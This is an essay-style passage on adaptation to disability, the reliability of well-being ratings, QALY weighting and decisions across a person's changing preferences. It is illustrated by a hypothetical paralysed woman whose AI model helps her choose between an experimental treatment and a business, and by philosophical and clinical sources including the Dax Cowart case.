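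But she would also adapt to some extent if the treatment failed. If that outcome would really be worth 1, the clinic is worth trying whenever the chance of success is above (2 − 1) / (4 − 1), or about 33%, and she should accept after all. If an assistant told her how well people adapt to paralysis, but not how well they adapt to paralysis with less money and possibly more pain, it would bias her against the clinic.

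#### Memory

Even people who have lived both with and without a condition can misremember what it was like. In *Misremembering Colostomies?*, Smith and colleagues (2006) asked current and former patients to rate life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Former patients, whose colostomies had been reversed, rated life with one lower than current patients did. They may have forgotten how well they had coped, or they may never have adapted as fully because they expected the colostomy to be temporary.

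Memory can also distort comparisons in the other direction. Bruno and colleagues mention evidence that paraplegic people remember their past as happier than other people remember theirs. If Ana says at 39 that her life before the fall was a 10, the assistant can check its records and see that she rated it an 8 at the time.

### When people answer a different question

In *A Matter of Taste?*, Pols and Limburg (2015) doubt that everyone is rating the same thing, which the discussion so far has assumed. They point out that people grade their overall quality of life on some questionnaires and report whether they have problems walking about on others. Someone who can't walk will score badly on the walking question however much she enjoys her life.

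Pols and Limburg studied Dutch patients with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Many patients have to decide whether to have a feeding tube, and trials had not clearly shown whether the tube improves quality of life. Pols and Limburg interviewed 11 patients who were expecting a tube or already using one, observed consultations, and drew on a colleague's material about 28 other patients.

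Newly diagnosed patients saw the feeding tube as a symbol of decline and put it off as long as they could. Doctors at the hospital had to abandon a planned trial that would have decided the timing for some patients, because patients wouldn't enrol. Later, when eating took all day and patients were afraid of choking, the tube could be a relief. Some still refused it because they felt it would disfigure them, while others didn't care how it looked. Pols and Limburg conclude that what the tube is to patients and how they value it both change during the illness, which an average score across all patients hides.

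The same may be true of Ana and her wheelchair. In the message to her friend, a wheelchair meant the end of her life in the mountains, whereas at 39 it is how she gets to work. If the assistant records that she disliked wheelchairs at 33 and likes them at 39, it will conclude that her preference reversed, but she may have been rating two different things.

Disabled people and outsiders can also mean different things by "health". Jamoom and colleagues suggest that outsiders tend to treat disability as poor health, while disabled people may see the two as separate. If Ana tells a doctor her health is excellent, she may mean she has had no infections this year, but the doctor may think she is in denial.

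Her rating may also depend on her circumstances more than it appears to. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that social scientists have treated adaptation too much like getting used to a smell, when it also involves how people judge and cope with their situation, and what their physical and social surroundings allow. On this view, part of Ana's 8 comes from the adapted flat and the job, and her rating could fall if she lost them.

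### What the assistant can infer from an 8

Ana's 8 at 39 is good evidence that she finds her life worth living and isn't as unhappy as she was at three months, since recalibration is unlikely to explain so large a rise. But the 8 is weak evidence about whether she wants the treatment. Happy people with locked-in syndrome disagreed about resuscitation, and the stroke survivor who felt he was winning still very much wanted to recover. The assistant could learn more by asking her some further questions:

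- *"What were you comparing your life with when you said 8?"* She might have been thinking of last year, of other wheelchair users or of her life before the fall.
- *"If −5 is the worst time of your life and +5 is the best time before the fall, where are you now?"* This fixes the ends of the scale, although her memory of the best time may be too rosy.
- *"How do you feel right now?"* Asked at random moments over a few weeks, this would show whether her days are as good as her overall rating suggests.
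- *"How satisfied are you with your health, your work, your money and your friendships?"* If she gives her health a 4, treatment for pain might help her even if she has no interest in the clinic.
- *"What would turn your 8 into a 5?"* If she says losing the flat or running out of money, she should be careful about how much of her savings she puts into the business.
- *"Would you take a treatment that was free, safe and certain to let you walk?"* If she says yes, she still wants to walk and is refusing the clinic because of its price, its risks or its 5% odds. The assistant should then keep looking for better treatments while it helps her start the business.

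## Whose judgement of a disability should count

When Ana says at 39 that her life is good, a friend who has never used a wheelchair may think she is hiding how bad it really is. Philosophers disagree about whether the friend's doubt is justified. Health economists face a practical version of this question, because the value they put on treating a disability depends on whom they ask.

### Barnes's case for believing disabled people

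The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks that doubts about disabled people's judgements of their own lives are usually unjustified. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* (2016), she defends the "mere-difference view", on which a disability makes someone different but doesn't by itself make her worse off. On the opposing "bad-difference view", disability would lower well-being even without stigma and social barriers. Barnes limits her account to physical disabilities.

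Her view is more modest than it may sound. Barnes has limited mobility and says she would be at a disadvantage in running and lifting in any society, however just. But she denies that having fewer abilities or options reliably lowers well-being. Nobody assumes that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a better life than other people because his body can do more. Begon explains in a review, *Elizabeth Barnes, The Minority Body* (2018), that Barnes accepts that a disability can be bad for part of someone's life, or for a time, without making the whole life worse. Ana's paralysis, for example, ended her climbing but also led her to maps.

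Barnes's main reason for believing disabled people is that those who dismiss what minorities say about their own lives have often been wrong, and their errors have done serious harm. Most people dismissed what gay people said in the 1950s and what transgender people said in the 1980s. Barnes accepts that disabled people can be mistaken, but she thinks anyone who calls them systematically mistaken needs a much better reason than a feeling that disability must be bad.

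Dismissing what someone says can also wrong her. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads hearers to believe a speaker less than they should. If Ana's friend believes everyone else who says they are happy, but doubts Ana only because she uses a wheelchair, the friend does her this kind of injustice.

Barnes argues that if the friend dismissed Ana's contentment as only an adaptive preference, the same reasoning would discredit far too many people. Everyone's body rules out some options. Men can't give birth, and a gay man can't have a biological child with his partner, but few people would now tell him that his happiness is just adaptation. The reasoning would also discredit women who are happy being women. To apply it to Ana alone, the friend has to assume the very point in dispute, that paralysis is worse than these other limits.

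The comparison fits people born disabled better than it fits Ana, who lost options she had valued. The tests for adaptive preferences described earlier are therefore still worth applying to her.

### What Ana is in a position to know

Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, agrees that people are too quick to doubt disabled speakers, but argues that some of their claims deserve more trust than others. If Ana says she values her life as it is, she is reporting something she knows well, and Marsh thinks it would be unjust to disbelieve her or even to withhold belief. Marsh would place less trust in a claim that she is no worse off than she would have been without the fall, because it compares her life with one she never lived.

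Everyone has this difficulty. Marsh is confident that he is happier as a philosopher in Minnesota than he would have been as a lawyer in Australia, but he admits that he probably doesn't know. Ana is better placed to compare than someone paralysed from birth, because she walked for 34 years. But she hasn't lived the years from 34 to 39 as a climber, and she might have been happy or ruined her knees.

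Her assistant doesn't need to decide whether the fall made her life worse, because the answer doesn't affect what she should do with 200,000 euros now. Deciding about the clinic does require comparing her present life with walking again at 39. She knows her present life well and remembers walking, so her judgement deserves considerable weight, though she may be wrong about how she would respond to walking again.

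Marsh has the least trust in the claim that disabled people in general are no worse off, partly because their testimony is mixed. He quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, a writer with a disorder that makes bones break easily, who insists that the disorder is not good, however much wisdom or love comes from living with it. Marsh points out that if even 5% or 10% of disabled people strongly dislike their disability because of its physical effects, that could pull down the average. He concludes that there isn't enough evidence to assert the general claim, not that it is false.

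Chronic pain is the hardest case for Barnes. Forsdyke (2025), in *Well-Being, Pain and the Mere-Difference View of Disability*, contrasts an activist who is proud of her disability, pain included, with a philosopher who would give anything to be rid of his pain. Forsdyke argues that the good things about a disability don't increase with the pain. Someone can enjoy the same friendships in a disability community whether her pain is 2 or 9 out of 10. Barnes (2020), in *Replies to Commentaries*, herself writes that a mere-difference view of health "would be a disaster", since good health matters to well-being. The assistant should therefore treat Ana's paralysis and her pain separately. Her contentment with a wheelchair is no reason to think she would be content with the extra pain the clinic's treatment might cause.

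Marsh also thinks that Barnes's argument about gay people and women is less powerful than it looks. A sceptic who believes that disability is bad and being gay is not can apply the idea of adaptation only to disability. Barnes's argument from past mistakes can also be taken too far. Hermits who don't want human company are also a minority, and many people believe that these hermits are missing something important, although Marsh finds this hard to prove.

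These replies let a sceptic keep an existing belief, but they aren't evidence that Ana in particular is mistaken. Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that neither of the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences supports a blanket claim that adaptation has distorted disabled people's judgements of their lives.

Marsh favours more trust, for two reasons of his own. First, the psychological processes that supposedly deceive disabled people operate in everyone, so a consistent sceptic would have to doubt her own happiness too. Second, there is a moral risk, because wrongly doubting a disabled person may hurt and insult her. The first reason applies to Ana's records. If the assistant marks down her 8 at 39 because people adapt to their circumstances, it should consider marking down her 8 at 33 for the same reason.

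### The harm of becoming disabled

Barnes (2014), in *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability*, answers the common objection that if disability doesn't make people worse off, causing it would seem permissible. She imagines Amy and Ben playing with lasers in a laboratory. As *Elective Impairment Minus Elective Disability* recounts the case, Amy carelessly blinds Ben, then tells him she has done nothing wrong because being disabled is no worse than not being disabled.

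Barnes thinks Amy did wrong, for reasons that hold even if blindness isn't bad. Amy interfered with Ben's life without his consent, and she imposed what philosophers call transition costs. Ben must relearn how to get around, may have to change jobs, and will probably be miserable for some time, even if he ends up as happy as before.

The philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu responded with a case in which nobody interferes. A person is about to become disabled without knowing it, and a bystander who could easily prevent it does nothing. The bystander seems to have acted wrongly, and Kahane and Savulescu think the natural explanation is that disability is bad. Barnes replies that *becoming* disabled can be a serious harm even if *being* disabled is not, so she can also hold that the bystander should have stepped in.

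In *Disability, Transition Costs, and the Things That Really Matter*, Ness and Barclay (2023) explain why the difficulties of adjusting to a disability can last so long. Newly disabled people tend to focus on what they have lost. The things that long-term disabled people enjoy, such as wheelchair sport or sign language, often take time to learn. A disability also affects so much of a person's life, including work and friendships, that she has to rebuild many parts of it at once.

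Ana's rating of 3 at three months is good evidence that becoming paralysed was terrible for her. It is much weaker evidence about her next forty years, and a system that used it to predict them would be treating the hardship of the transition as permanent.

Regaining an ability has drawbacks too. Ness and Barclay describe Mike May, who lost his sight at 3 and had it restored at 46. For months, the amount of visual information exhausted him. Ana would probably find walking again easier than May found seeing, since she walked for 34 years, but she would still have to rearrange a life she has built around a wheelchair. In the earlier example, the clinic was worth trying if its chance of success was above 25%. If the difficulty of readjusting lowers the value of success from 4 to 3.5, the chance has to be above about 29%.

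Ness and Barclay add that people don't always want what would make them happiest. Someone may stay with a partner she loves even if she believes she would eventually be happier with another. Similarly, Ana could reasonably put her map business ahead of the treatment because she is attached to the work and the people she does it with. An assistant that only maximised her predicted ratings would not account for this attachment.

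The harm of adjusting to a disability can't explain why it would be wrong to disable a newborn, who has no established way of life to lose. Ness and Barclay concede this and deny that causing disability in infancy is always wrong. According to Begon's review, Barnes goes further and sees no moral difference between causing an infant to be disabled and causing an infant to be non-disabled. Many people will find this a good reason to reject her view. Ana was an adult when she fell, though, so both sides can agree that the fall harmed her without making her present life a bad one.

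### Putting a number on a disability

Health services with limited budgets have to compare treatments for very different conditions. Many use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies years of life by a weight for their quality. The weight is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead.

The time trade-off described earlier is one way to find the weight. Someone who thinks seven years in full health would be as good as ten with the condition gives the condition a weight of 0.7. The Dutch patients with spinal cord injuries gave their own health about the same weight some months after going home. Suppose members of the public, asked to imagine the condition, give it only 0.5.

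| Treatment | QALYs gained, using the public's 0.5 | QALYs gained, using patients' 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for someone with ten years left to live | 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 | 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 |
| Ten more years of life with the injury | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 10 × 0.7 = 7 |

Suppose that each treatment costs 100,000 euros and the health service pays up to 25,000 euros per QALY. With the public's weight, both treatments cost 20,000 euros per QALY, so the service funds both. With the patients' weight, extending life costs about 14,000 euros per QALY and the cure about 33,000, so the service funds only the extension. Because patients rate their lives more highly than the public does, using their weight makes extending their lives more cost-effective and curing them less so.

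Countries differ on whose valuations to use. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) reported in *Whom should we ask?* that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for England and Wales, recommended the public's valuations, while Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency (TLV) preferred those of people who have the condition. In *Consideration of the limitations of cost-effectiveness analysis for severe-rare disease drugs*, a review by staff of a drug company and a consultancy, Pan, Skroumpelos and colleagues (2026) still list the use of patients' valuations among the open challenges.

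Helgesson and colleagues found arguments for one side or the other in 82 articles, and sorted them into 16 themes favouring patients and 19 favouring the public. These counts don't show which side is stronger, because many of the arguments mirror each other. Supporters of patients say that healthy people ignore adaptation, while supporters of the public say that adaptation distorts patients' judgement. Each side also says that the other has trouble telling apart health states far from its own. To a healthy person, being paralysed on one side may seem about as bad as being paralysed on one side and unable to speak, but to a patient the difference is huge. Patients may find it hard to judge small differences between states close to full health.

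Many of the arguments for using the public's judgement are that taxpayers fund the health service, so they should have a say in how it spends their money. Helgesson and colleagues reply that this concerns who should set priorities, not who knows best what a condition is like. They consider vested interests more relevant, since patients might exaggerate how bad their condition is to get treatment. In practice, patients often rate their condition as less bad than the public does, which makes a cure look less valuable.

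They conclude that patients are probably the more accurate source, mainly because patients are better informed, but don't regard this conclusion as final. If a health state is only how it feels to the patient, nobody can correct her. If it also includes what she is able to do, an outsider may notice a lost opportunity that she has stopped missing.

### Adaptation, from skill to denial

Whether adaptation makes Ana's judgement less reliable depends on how she adapted. Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002), in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, separate several elements of it. Here are the eight forms they list, with an example of how each might look in Ana:

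| Form of adaptation | Example |
|---|---|
| Skill enhancement | She gets into her car far faster than she once thought possible. |
| Activity adjustment | She still wants hard exercise and takes up handcycling. |
| Substantive goal adjustment | She comes to care more about making a good map than reaching a summit. |
| Altered conception of health | She decides that being healthy means having energy and no infections. |
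| Heightened stoicism | She trains herself to be happy with whatever she can achieve. |
| Lowered expectations | She resigns herself to never having an interesting job. |
| Suppressed recognition of full health | She no longer realises what walking would let her do. |
| Cognitive denial | She tells herself that her failing shoulder is fine. |

In *Adaptation and illness severity*, Jølstad (2023) reports that Menzel and colleagues would exclude the last three forms of adaptation in particular when a health service distributes resources. Stoicism is harder to classify, because Helgesson and colleagues found it among the arguments for both sides, with the same quotation supporting each.

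The assistant can check some of these explanations. If Ana's bookings show that she travels alone and her income is rising, skill and new activities probably explain much of her rating of 8. If she has cancelled three appointments about her shoulder, denial may explain some of it, and the assistant should raise the subject before she commits to years of work at a drawing desk. It should be more careful about calling her new goals resignation, because an outsider could describe the same change as resignation or as healthy adaptation.

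Jølstad argues that even the worse forms of adaptation do some good, because they reduce suffering. If two people have the same losses, the one who isn't miserable is better off in at least that respect. So if Ana has stopped thinking about what walking would let her do, the assistant has a reason to mention it when she is deciding about the clinic, but no reason to keep reminding her at other times.

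Some conditions are hard to adapt to. Jølstad names chronic pain and depression, and cites evidence that patients with depression rate their own health *lower* than the public does. So the assistant can't correct outsiders' estimates by always raising them. Ana's friends may be too optimistic if they think she would get used to the pain from a failed treatment as she got used to the wheelchair.

### Asking the public to think again

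In *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) tested whether healthy people would agree with patients if reminded that people adapt.

Such reminders seem to help with only part of the problem. In the study by Ubel and colleagues described earlier, the reminders raised healthy people's estimates of quality of life with paraplegia. But *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2008) found that thinking about adaptation did not change how much people would trade off to avoid a chronic illness.

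These people may want to keep their abilities for reasons other than happiness, in which case they aren't making a mistake. They may also simply dread the illness. *Thinking about it*, which used 1,173 surveys in the United States, found that answers to time trade-off questions were related to how often and how intensely people had negative thoughts about their health. This fits with dread but doesn't rule out the other explanation, since people also worry about losing things they have good reason to value.

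Before the fall, Ana wrote that she would spend everything she had to walk again. We can't assume she would have taken this back if someone had told her how well people adapt. The assistant could reasonably treat her message as a poor forecast of how she would feel and still take it seriously as a statement of how much she valued walking at the time.

### What carries over to one person's assistant

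The arguments about who knows best apply to Ana's assistant much as they do to a health service. They give the assistant reason to start from Ana's own judgement and check it where her records give specific grounds for doubt, as her records do in the case of her shoulder.

The arguments about public money mostly don't apply, because Ana is spending her own 200,000 euros and no taxpayer has a claim to decide how good her life is. A vested interest is a problem when patients compete for a shared budget, but Ana's interest in the result is the reason the decision is hers. Some health economists also compare a public health system to insurance, which people choose before they know whether they will fall ill. That argument would apply if Ana had made a plan for paralysis while she was healthy, but she only wrote one message to a friend.

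When she asks for public help, her contentment doesn't settle what she is entitled to. Suppose she applies for a state-funded wheelchair and the form includes a question about how satisfied she is with her life. Some health economists worry that patients who have worked hard to adapt will lose out to those who haven't, because treatment seems to benefit them less. The assistant should therefore help her describe what she can't do without the wheelchair, and not offer her satisfaction rating of 8 as evidence that she can manage.

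The public's view could still influence the assistant even if nobody intended it to. If developers based the assistant's prior mainly on people who can walk, it might start from something like the public's 0.5. It would then need a lot of evidence from Ana to move its estimate close to hers. This would have the same effect as the friend's doubt, except that Ana couldn't see it or argue with it. A prior based on reports from people with spinal cord injuries would be more accurate, provided the assistant also allowed for how much those people differ.

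## Weighing earlier and later selves

Even someone who fully trusts Ana's judgement of her own life has to decide which of her judgements to follow. She put recovery first at 33 and again three months after the fall, but at 39 she puts her business first. If a sister disagreed with her about the money, the assistant could side with Ana because the life and the money are Ana's, but that reasoning doesn't help it choose between two views that are both hers.

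### Desires the person has left behind

Many people would say that the decision is Ana's to make now and that her old wishes no longer count. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit questions this with an example from his own life. When he was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He did lose the desire, and he asks whether it still gives him a reason to write poems. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) quotes the passage and a reply from Richard Brandt, who finds it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago.

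Many wishes are meant to apply only as long as the person still has them. If Ana plans a curry for Friday and on Friday doesn't want one, skipping it wrongs nobody. Her message about spending everything to walk again may have been a wish of this kind. She probably didn't mean that the money should be spent even if she came to prefer something else, although we can't be sure from one message.

Ideals are harder to set aside. In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit a large estate. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later he changes his mind and asks her to release him from the document. As Pettigrew explains, Parfit argues that a person can cancel a promise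 only if he is still closely connected to the self who received it, through such things as shared memories and beliefs. The older nobleman may not be connected closely enough to release his wife from her promise. His document resembles an advance directive, but Ana never made one or asked for such a promise, so her assistant has no such commitment to her earlier self.

*The Desire Machine* describes what goes wrong if we always favor a person's earlier self or always favor the later one. People who stop wanting something usually stop trying to get it, so nearly every change is a mistake by the standard of their earlier desires, even giving up the ambitions they had at five. If we judge by their later desires instead, we approve too many changes. For example, a machine that made people want whatever actually happens would leave all its users lying around doing nothing and approving of the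 result. The paper's solution is that satisfying a desire benefits someone more when its object is more worth wanting. That rules out the machine, but it requires a standard of what is worth wanting that doesn't come from the person's own desires.

### Judging a life by the self who leads it

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Bykvist argues that how she feels about a life while leading it counts, and that how she would have felt about it if she had never led it is irrelevant.

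Suppose a woman would rate marriage 4 and single life 6 if she were married, but marriage 7 and single life 5 if she were single. She should compare the ratings she would give each life while living it, which are 4 for marriage and 5 for single life, and so stay single.

For Ana at 39, this means comparing the lives still open to her. Suppose she would rate her life 8 if she ran the business, 9 if the treatment worked and 5 if it failed. With a 5% chance of success, the expected rating for choosing the clinic is 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.2, so the business is the better choice. The opinion of wheelchairs she held at 33 doesn't count because she had never lived with one.

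The approach is attractive for an assistant because it needs only forecasts of how each life would go. But it seems to have trouble with the desire machine, whose users approve of their lives while leading them. An assistant could satisfy the approach by persuading Ana to want very little.

### Experiences that are hard to value in advance

Forecasts are themselves a problem if nobody can know what a life is like before living it. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) sets out the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to take the act A with the highest value:

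$$V(A) = \sum_S p(S)\,U(AS)$$

Here p(S) is how likely the person thinks it is that the world is in state S, and U(AS) is how good it would be for her to do A in that state.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some choices people can't fill in U. Some experiences, such as seeing colour for the first time, teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way. Some also change what she cares about. Paul thinks having a first child typically does both, so a woman can't rationally choose it by imagining how good it would be for her. On this view, Ana at 33 had no proper basis for rating life with paralysis, and her low opinion of it was largely a guess.

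Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that people can imagine pregnancy and parenthood in advance, and that even if they couldn't, a woman could choose rationally by relying on what parents tell her. Ana could likewise have asked people with spinal cord injuries.

Pettigrew replies that a person can treat her own future valuation as another uncertainty. At 33, Ana might have given a 50% chance to valuing life with paralysis at 8, a 30% chance to 5 and a 20% chance to 2, for a weighted average of 5.9. Paul objects that choosing this way is inauthentic, because the person stops looking at her future from her own point of view. Paul suggests deciding instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. That may suit a decision about having children, but curiosity seems a poor reason for Ana to spend 200,000 euros on a treatment she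 expects to fail.

Paul's objection is weaker against an assistant's forecasts than against Ana's own deliberation, because the assistant has to predict her preferences from evidence anyway. But better forecasts address only half of the problem Paul raises. At 33, Ana could have known exactly how much she would love drawing maps at 39 and still not have cared, because maps meant little to her then.

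### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew came to this subject after struggling for years over whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change his values. His proposal is to treat a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves, and to take a weighted average of what they value. Leaving out a refinement that lets the weights vary with circumstances, the value of an act a is

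$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s)\sum_i \alpha_i\,U_i(a,s)$$

where Uᵢ is the utility function of self i, αᵢ is the weight that self receives, and the weights add up to 1. The probabilities P(s) are the ones the person believes now.

Suppose Ana's assistant has these ratings out of ten. It inferred the first row from her message to a friend, and Ana supplied the other two.

| When | Pursuing recovery | Building a life with the disability |
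|---|---|---|
| Before the injury | 10 | 2 |
| At three months | 9 | 1 |
| At five years | 3 | 8 |

With equal weights, recovery wins by 7.3 to 3.7. If the first two selves get 0.1 each and Ana at 39 gets 0.8, building a life wins by 6.7 to 4.3. To find where the answer turns, let w be the weight on Ana at 39 and let the other two share the rest equally. Each earlier self prefers recovery by 8 points, and Ana at 39 prefers building a life by 5, so the options tie when

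$$8(1-w) = 5w, \qquad w = \tfrac{8}{13} \approx 0.62$$

This calculation assumes that all six ratings already allow for the 5% odds. Pettigrew's formula counts a person's past values but not her past beliefs. If Ana's 9 at three months depended on her belief in a 40% chance, the assistant has to work out what rating she would have given at 5%. If the two earlier ratings for recovery would then have been 4 and 2 instead of 10 and 9, building a life would score higher, 3.7 to 3.0, even with equal weights. The assistant should therefore correct the ratings for outdated beliefs before it chooses the weights.

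Three equal weights are also less neutral than they look. A few months of grief count as much as all the years before the fall, just because the assistant happened to record a rating then, and the selves who will live with the decision don't count at all. Suppose the assistant instead counts every year equally: ten years before the fall, half a year of acute grief, four and a half years with her present values, and forty more with those values unchanged. Building a life then scores higher, by about 6.8 to 4.3. But most of that result depends on the forecast that her values won't change again, when they have already changed once.

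### Where the weights come from

Pettigrew thinks rationality places hardly any limits on the weights a person gives her earlier and later selves. It doesn't require equal weights, because a person who had to use them could end up alienated from her own decisions. Ana would feel this way if the assistant booked the clinic when she was 39 based on the preferences of two selves she no longer agrees with.

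He instead offers considerations that a person might use, all based on Parfit's idea that we should care more about the selves to whom we are more closely connected. These connections include shared memories, beliefs and values. Ana at 39 remembers being 33 and still wants to master something difficult in the mountains, so she has some reason to listen to that self. But on the question of recovery, weighting selves by shared values favours whichever selves agree with her now.

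A past self may also have made sacrifices for the present one. Pettigrew imagines Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni leans slightly against going, but decides to go because her grandmother wanted it. Few people would call that a mistake. Similarly, Ana has 200,000 euros because for years she paid insurance premiums with money she could have spent on climbing trips. Pettigrew uses such cases to argue against Brandt that giving past values some weight is at least permissible, which is a much weaker claim than that Ana must fund the clinic.

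Some states of mind may be ones that should get no weight. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is overcome by terror on his deathbed and wants a priest. He thinks Bill's values probably haven't changed, and that fear is interfering with how they normally guide his actions. Brenda, by contrast, finds God in front of a Michelangelo sculpture and is fatally injured on the way home. Her wish for a priest expresses values she really holds. If grief affected Ana at three months as terror affects Bill, the assistant should leave the three-month row out of the table. With equal weights, recovery would still score higher, by 6.5 to 5, because she had also favoured it before the fall.

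The formula is useful for showing what weight a decision depends on, but it doesn't determine who has the authority to set the weights. If Ana sets them at 39, she can give her current self a weight of 0.8 and get the answer she already wanted. If the assistant or its developers set them, they can decide the case without discussing the clinic.

### Whether the ratings share a scale

The sum also assumes that a point is worth the same in every row. Standard decision theory doesn't support this. Doubling all of one self's utilities changes the sum but not the choices they predict for her, so her choices can't show which version is right. If each of Ana's points at 39 is worth two of her earlier ones, the turning point falls from 0.62 to 0.44. If each is worth more than 3.2, building a life has the higher sum even with equal weights.

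Some economists doubt that comparing utilities between people means anything, and the same doubt can apply to one person at different times. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to possible solutions, including the zero–one rule, which rescales each self's utilities so that her best outcome gets 1 and her worst gets 0. If the two options are the only outcomes, the rule turns Ana's table into a vote that recovery wins by two to one, and the turning point is 0.5. The drawback is that a self who barely cares gets as much influence as one who is desperate.

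Another solution is to find something that both selves value equally and use it to put their preferences on a common scale. The assistant might assume that the difference between a good night's sleep and a night of toothache mattered as much to Ana at 33 as it does at 39. That is plausible for many people, but less so for someone whose injury has changed how she experiences pain. Asking her to rate both periods now wouldn't avoid the problem, because Ana at 39 would be rating the earlier period for a younger self who may have felt differently.

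### Being glad afterwards

At three months, someone might have told Ana to forget the clinic because in five years she would be glad she had. Harman (2009) examines this kind of argument in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. It often works. For example, if Harman stays in to work on a paper instead of seeing a film, she will be glad tomorrow, and that is a good sign that she should stay in.

But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can also predict that she'll be glad she didn't wait, because she will love the child. Harman accepts that this later preference would be entirely reasonable but still thinks the girl should wait. The preference would be reasonable because she would love a particular child, and that child doesn't exist when she is deciding. So a preference can be reasonable later without being reasonable now, even if the person learns nothing false in between.

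Harman makes the same argument about parents who decline to treat their baby's deafness and later love the deaf adult their child has become. That example assumes that being deaf is worse than hearing, which someone with Barnes's view of disability would dispute. The example of the girl doesn't depend on that assumption.

Choosing whatever would make a person gladdest doesn't solve the problem. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, yet if she had the child, she would be gladder about her choice than if she had stopped at four. Her case also counts against Bykvist's principle as *The Desire Machine* describes it, which compares lives by how strongly each future self would want her own.

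The assistant therefore needs to ask why Ana would be glad. If she would be glad at 39 because the treatment turned out not to work, that fact mattered at three months too. If she would be glad because she loves colleagues she met through drawing maps, that was no reason to refuse the clinic before she had met them. But at 39 she has those friendships and can reasonably give them weight when deciding what to do next. Harman's criticism thus applies to using Ana's future preferences against her at three months, and much less to following the preferences she has at 39.

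It also applies to an adviser who takes credit for later approval. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a test that allows a government to nudge people towards a choice if they would approve by their own standards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein worry that people might approve afterwards only because the choice had changed their values. If the assistant steered Ana towards maps in hospital, her thanks at 39 wouldn't prove that it had been right to do so.

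### Good for her now, bad for her then

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, uses transformative experiences to explain how the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good from another. Such an experience may leave her with a preference that looks worrying to outsiders. Once she has that preference, satisfying it can be better for her than getting what she would have wanted after a different experience. Judged from before the change, however, the different experience might have been better for her. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on the most widely defended accounts of well-being.

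Suppose that when Ana left hospital at 34, she could have trained to live independently, and would have come to value that life at 8. She could instead have moved into her parents' spare room, where she would have grown fond of the quiet and come to value her life there at 6. After five years there, she would value independent living at only 3. Training would therefore have been better for her at 34, by 8 to 6, but if she had moved in with her parents, staying would be better at 39, by 6 to 3.

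These judgements are compatible because they concern different times. An assistant would see no harm in having encouraged the spare room if it considered only Ana's contentment at 39, and it might push her to leave a home she now loves if it considered only what would have been best at 34.

### Dax Cowart

In 1973, a gas explosion in Texas killed Dax Cowart's father and burned about two-thirds of Cowart's body. Cowart, a 25-year-old former Air Force pilot, lost his sight and the use of his hands. For more than a year he asked doctors to stop treating him and let him die. *Why Dax's Case Still Matters* (Parsi and Winslade, 2019) reports that the psychiatrist the hospital brought in found him competent to decide, and that doctors continued the painful treatment anyway.

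Cowart later became a lawyer. In a 1996 discussion with Robert Burt, published as *Confronting Death* (Cowart and Burt 1998), he called himself happier than most people and admitted he had been wrong about what his life would be like. Yet he held that the doctors should have let him refuse treatment. He said he regularly asked himself whether, knowing what he now knew, he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die, and the answer was always yes.

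A system that recorded only Cowart's later happiness would conclude that his doctors had been right. But his position is consistent. A good outcome doesn't show that someone else was entitled to impose it, and he didn't think it made up for the pain. He said it took seven years for his life to become really worth living, and in that time he twice tried to kill himself.

Even so, people's later accounts of their earlier reasons aren't perfectly reliable. In 1996 Cowart said that pain had been his overriding reason for refusing treatment, and that his future quality of life had mattered much less. But in the interview with his psychiatrist during that treatment, part of which Burt read out, he said he didn't want to go on blind and crippled. He may have had both reasons all along, or he may have come to rank them differently as he began to enjoy his life.

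Other survivors disagree with Cowart. In *Getting Past Dax*, Gerrek (2018) tells the story of Andrea Rubin, who suffered burns to 58% of her body in 2014. While she lay sedated, her friends begged the doctors to let her die, but her father consented to treatment. Rubin says her friends were right about what she would have wanted, but that the doctors would have been wrong to let her die. She doubts she could make medical decisions until weeks after the sedation ended. Gerrek also cites a small study of burn survivors, none of whom thought withdrawing treatment would have been appropriate for them. But researchers can interview only people who lived, and Parsi and Winslade note that Rubin had much better pain control than Cowart.

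Cowart and Rubin both valued the lives they went on to have, so their later happiness can't explain why they disagree about the treatment. Their capacity to decide and the pain they had to bear seem more relevant. Burt argued that doctors should at least question a refusal and argue with the patient before accepting it. Cowart partly agreed, but he would accept no more than a day of such argument for someone in pain like his, and perhaps weeks or months for someone in less pain.

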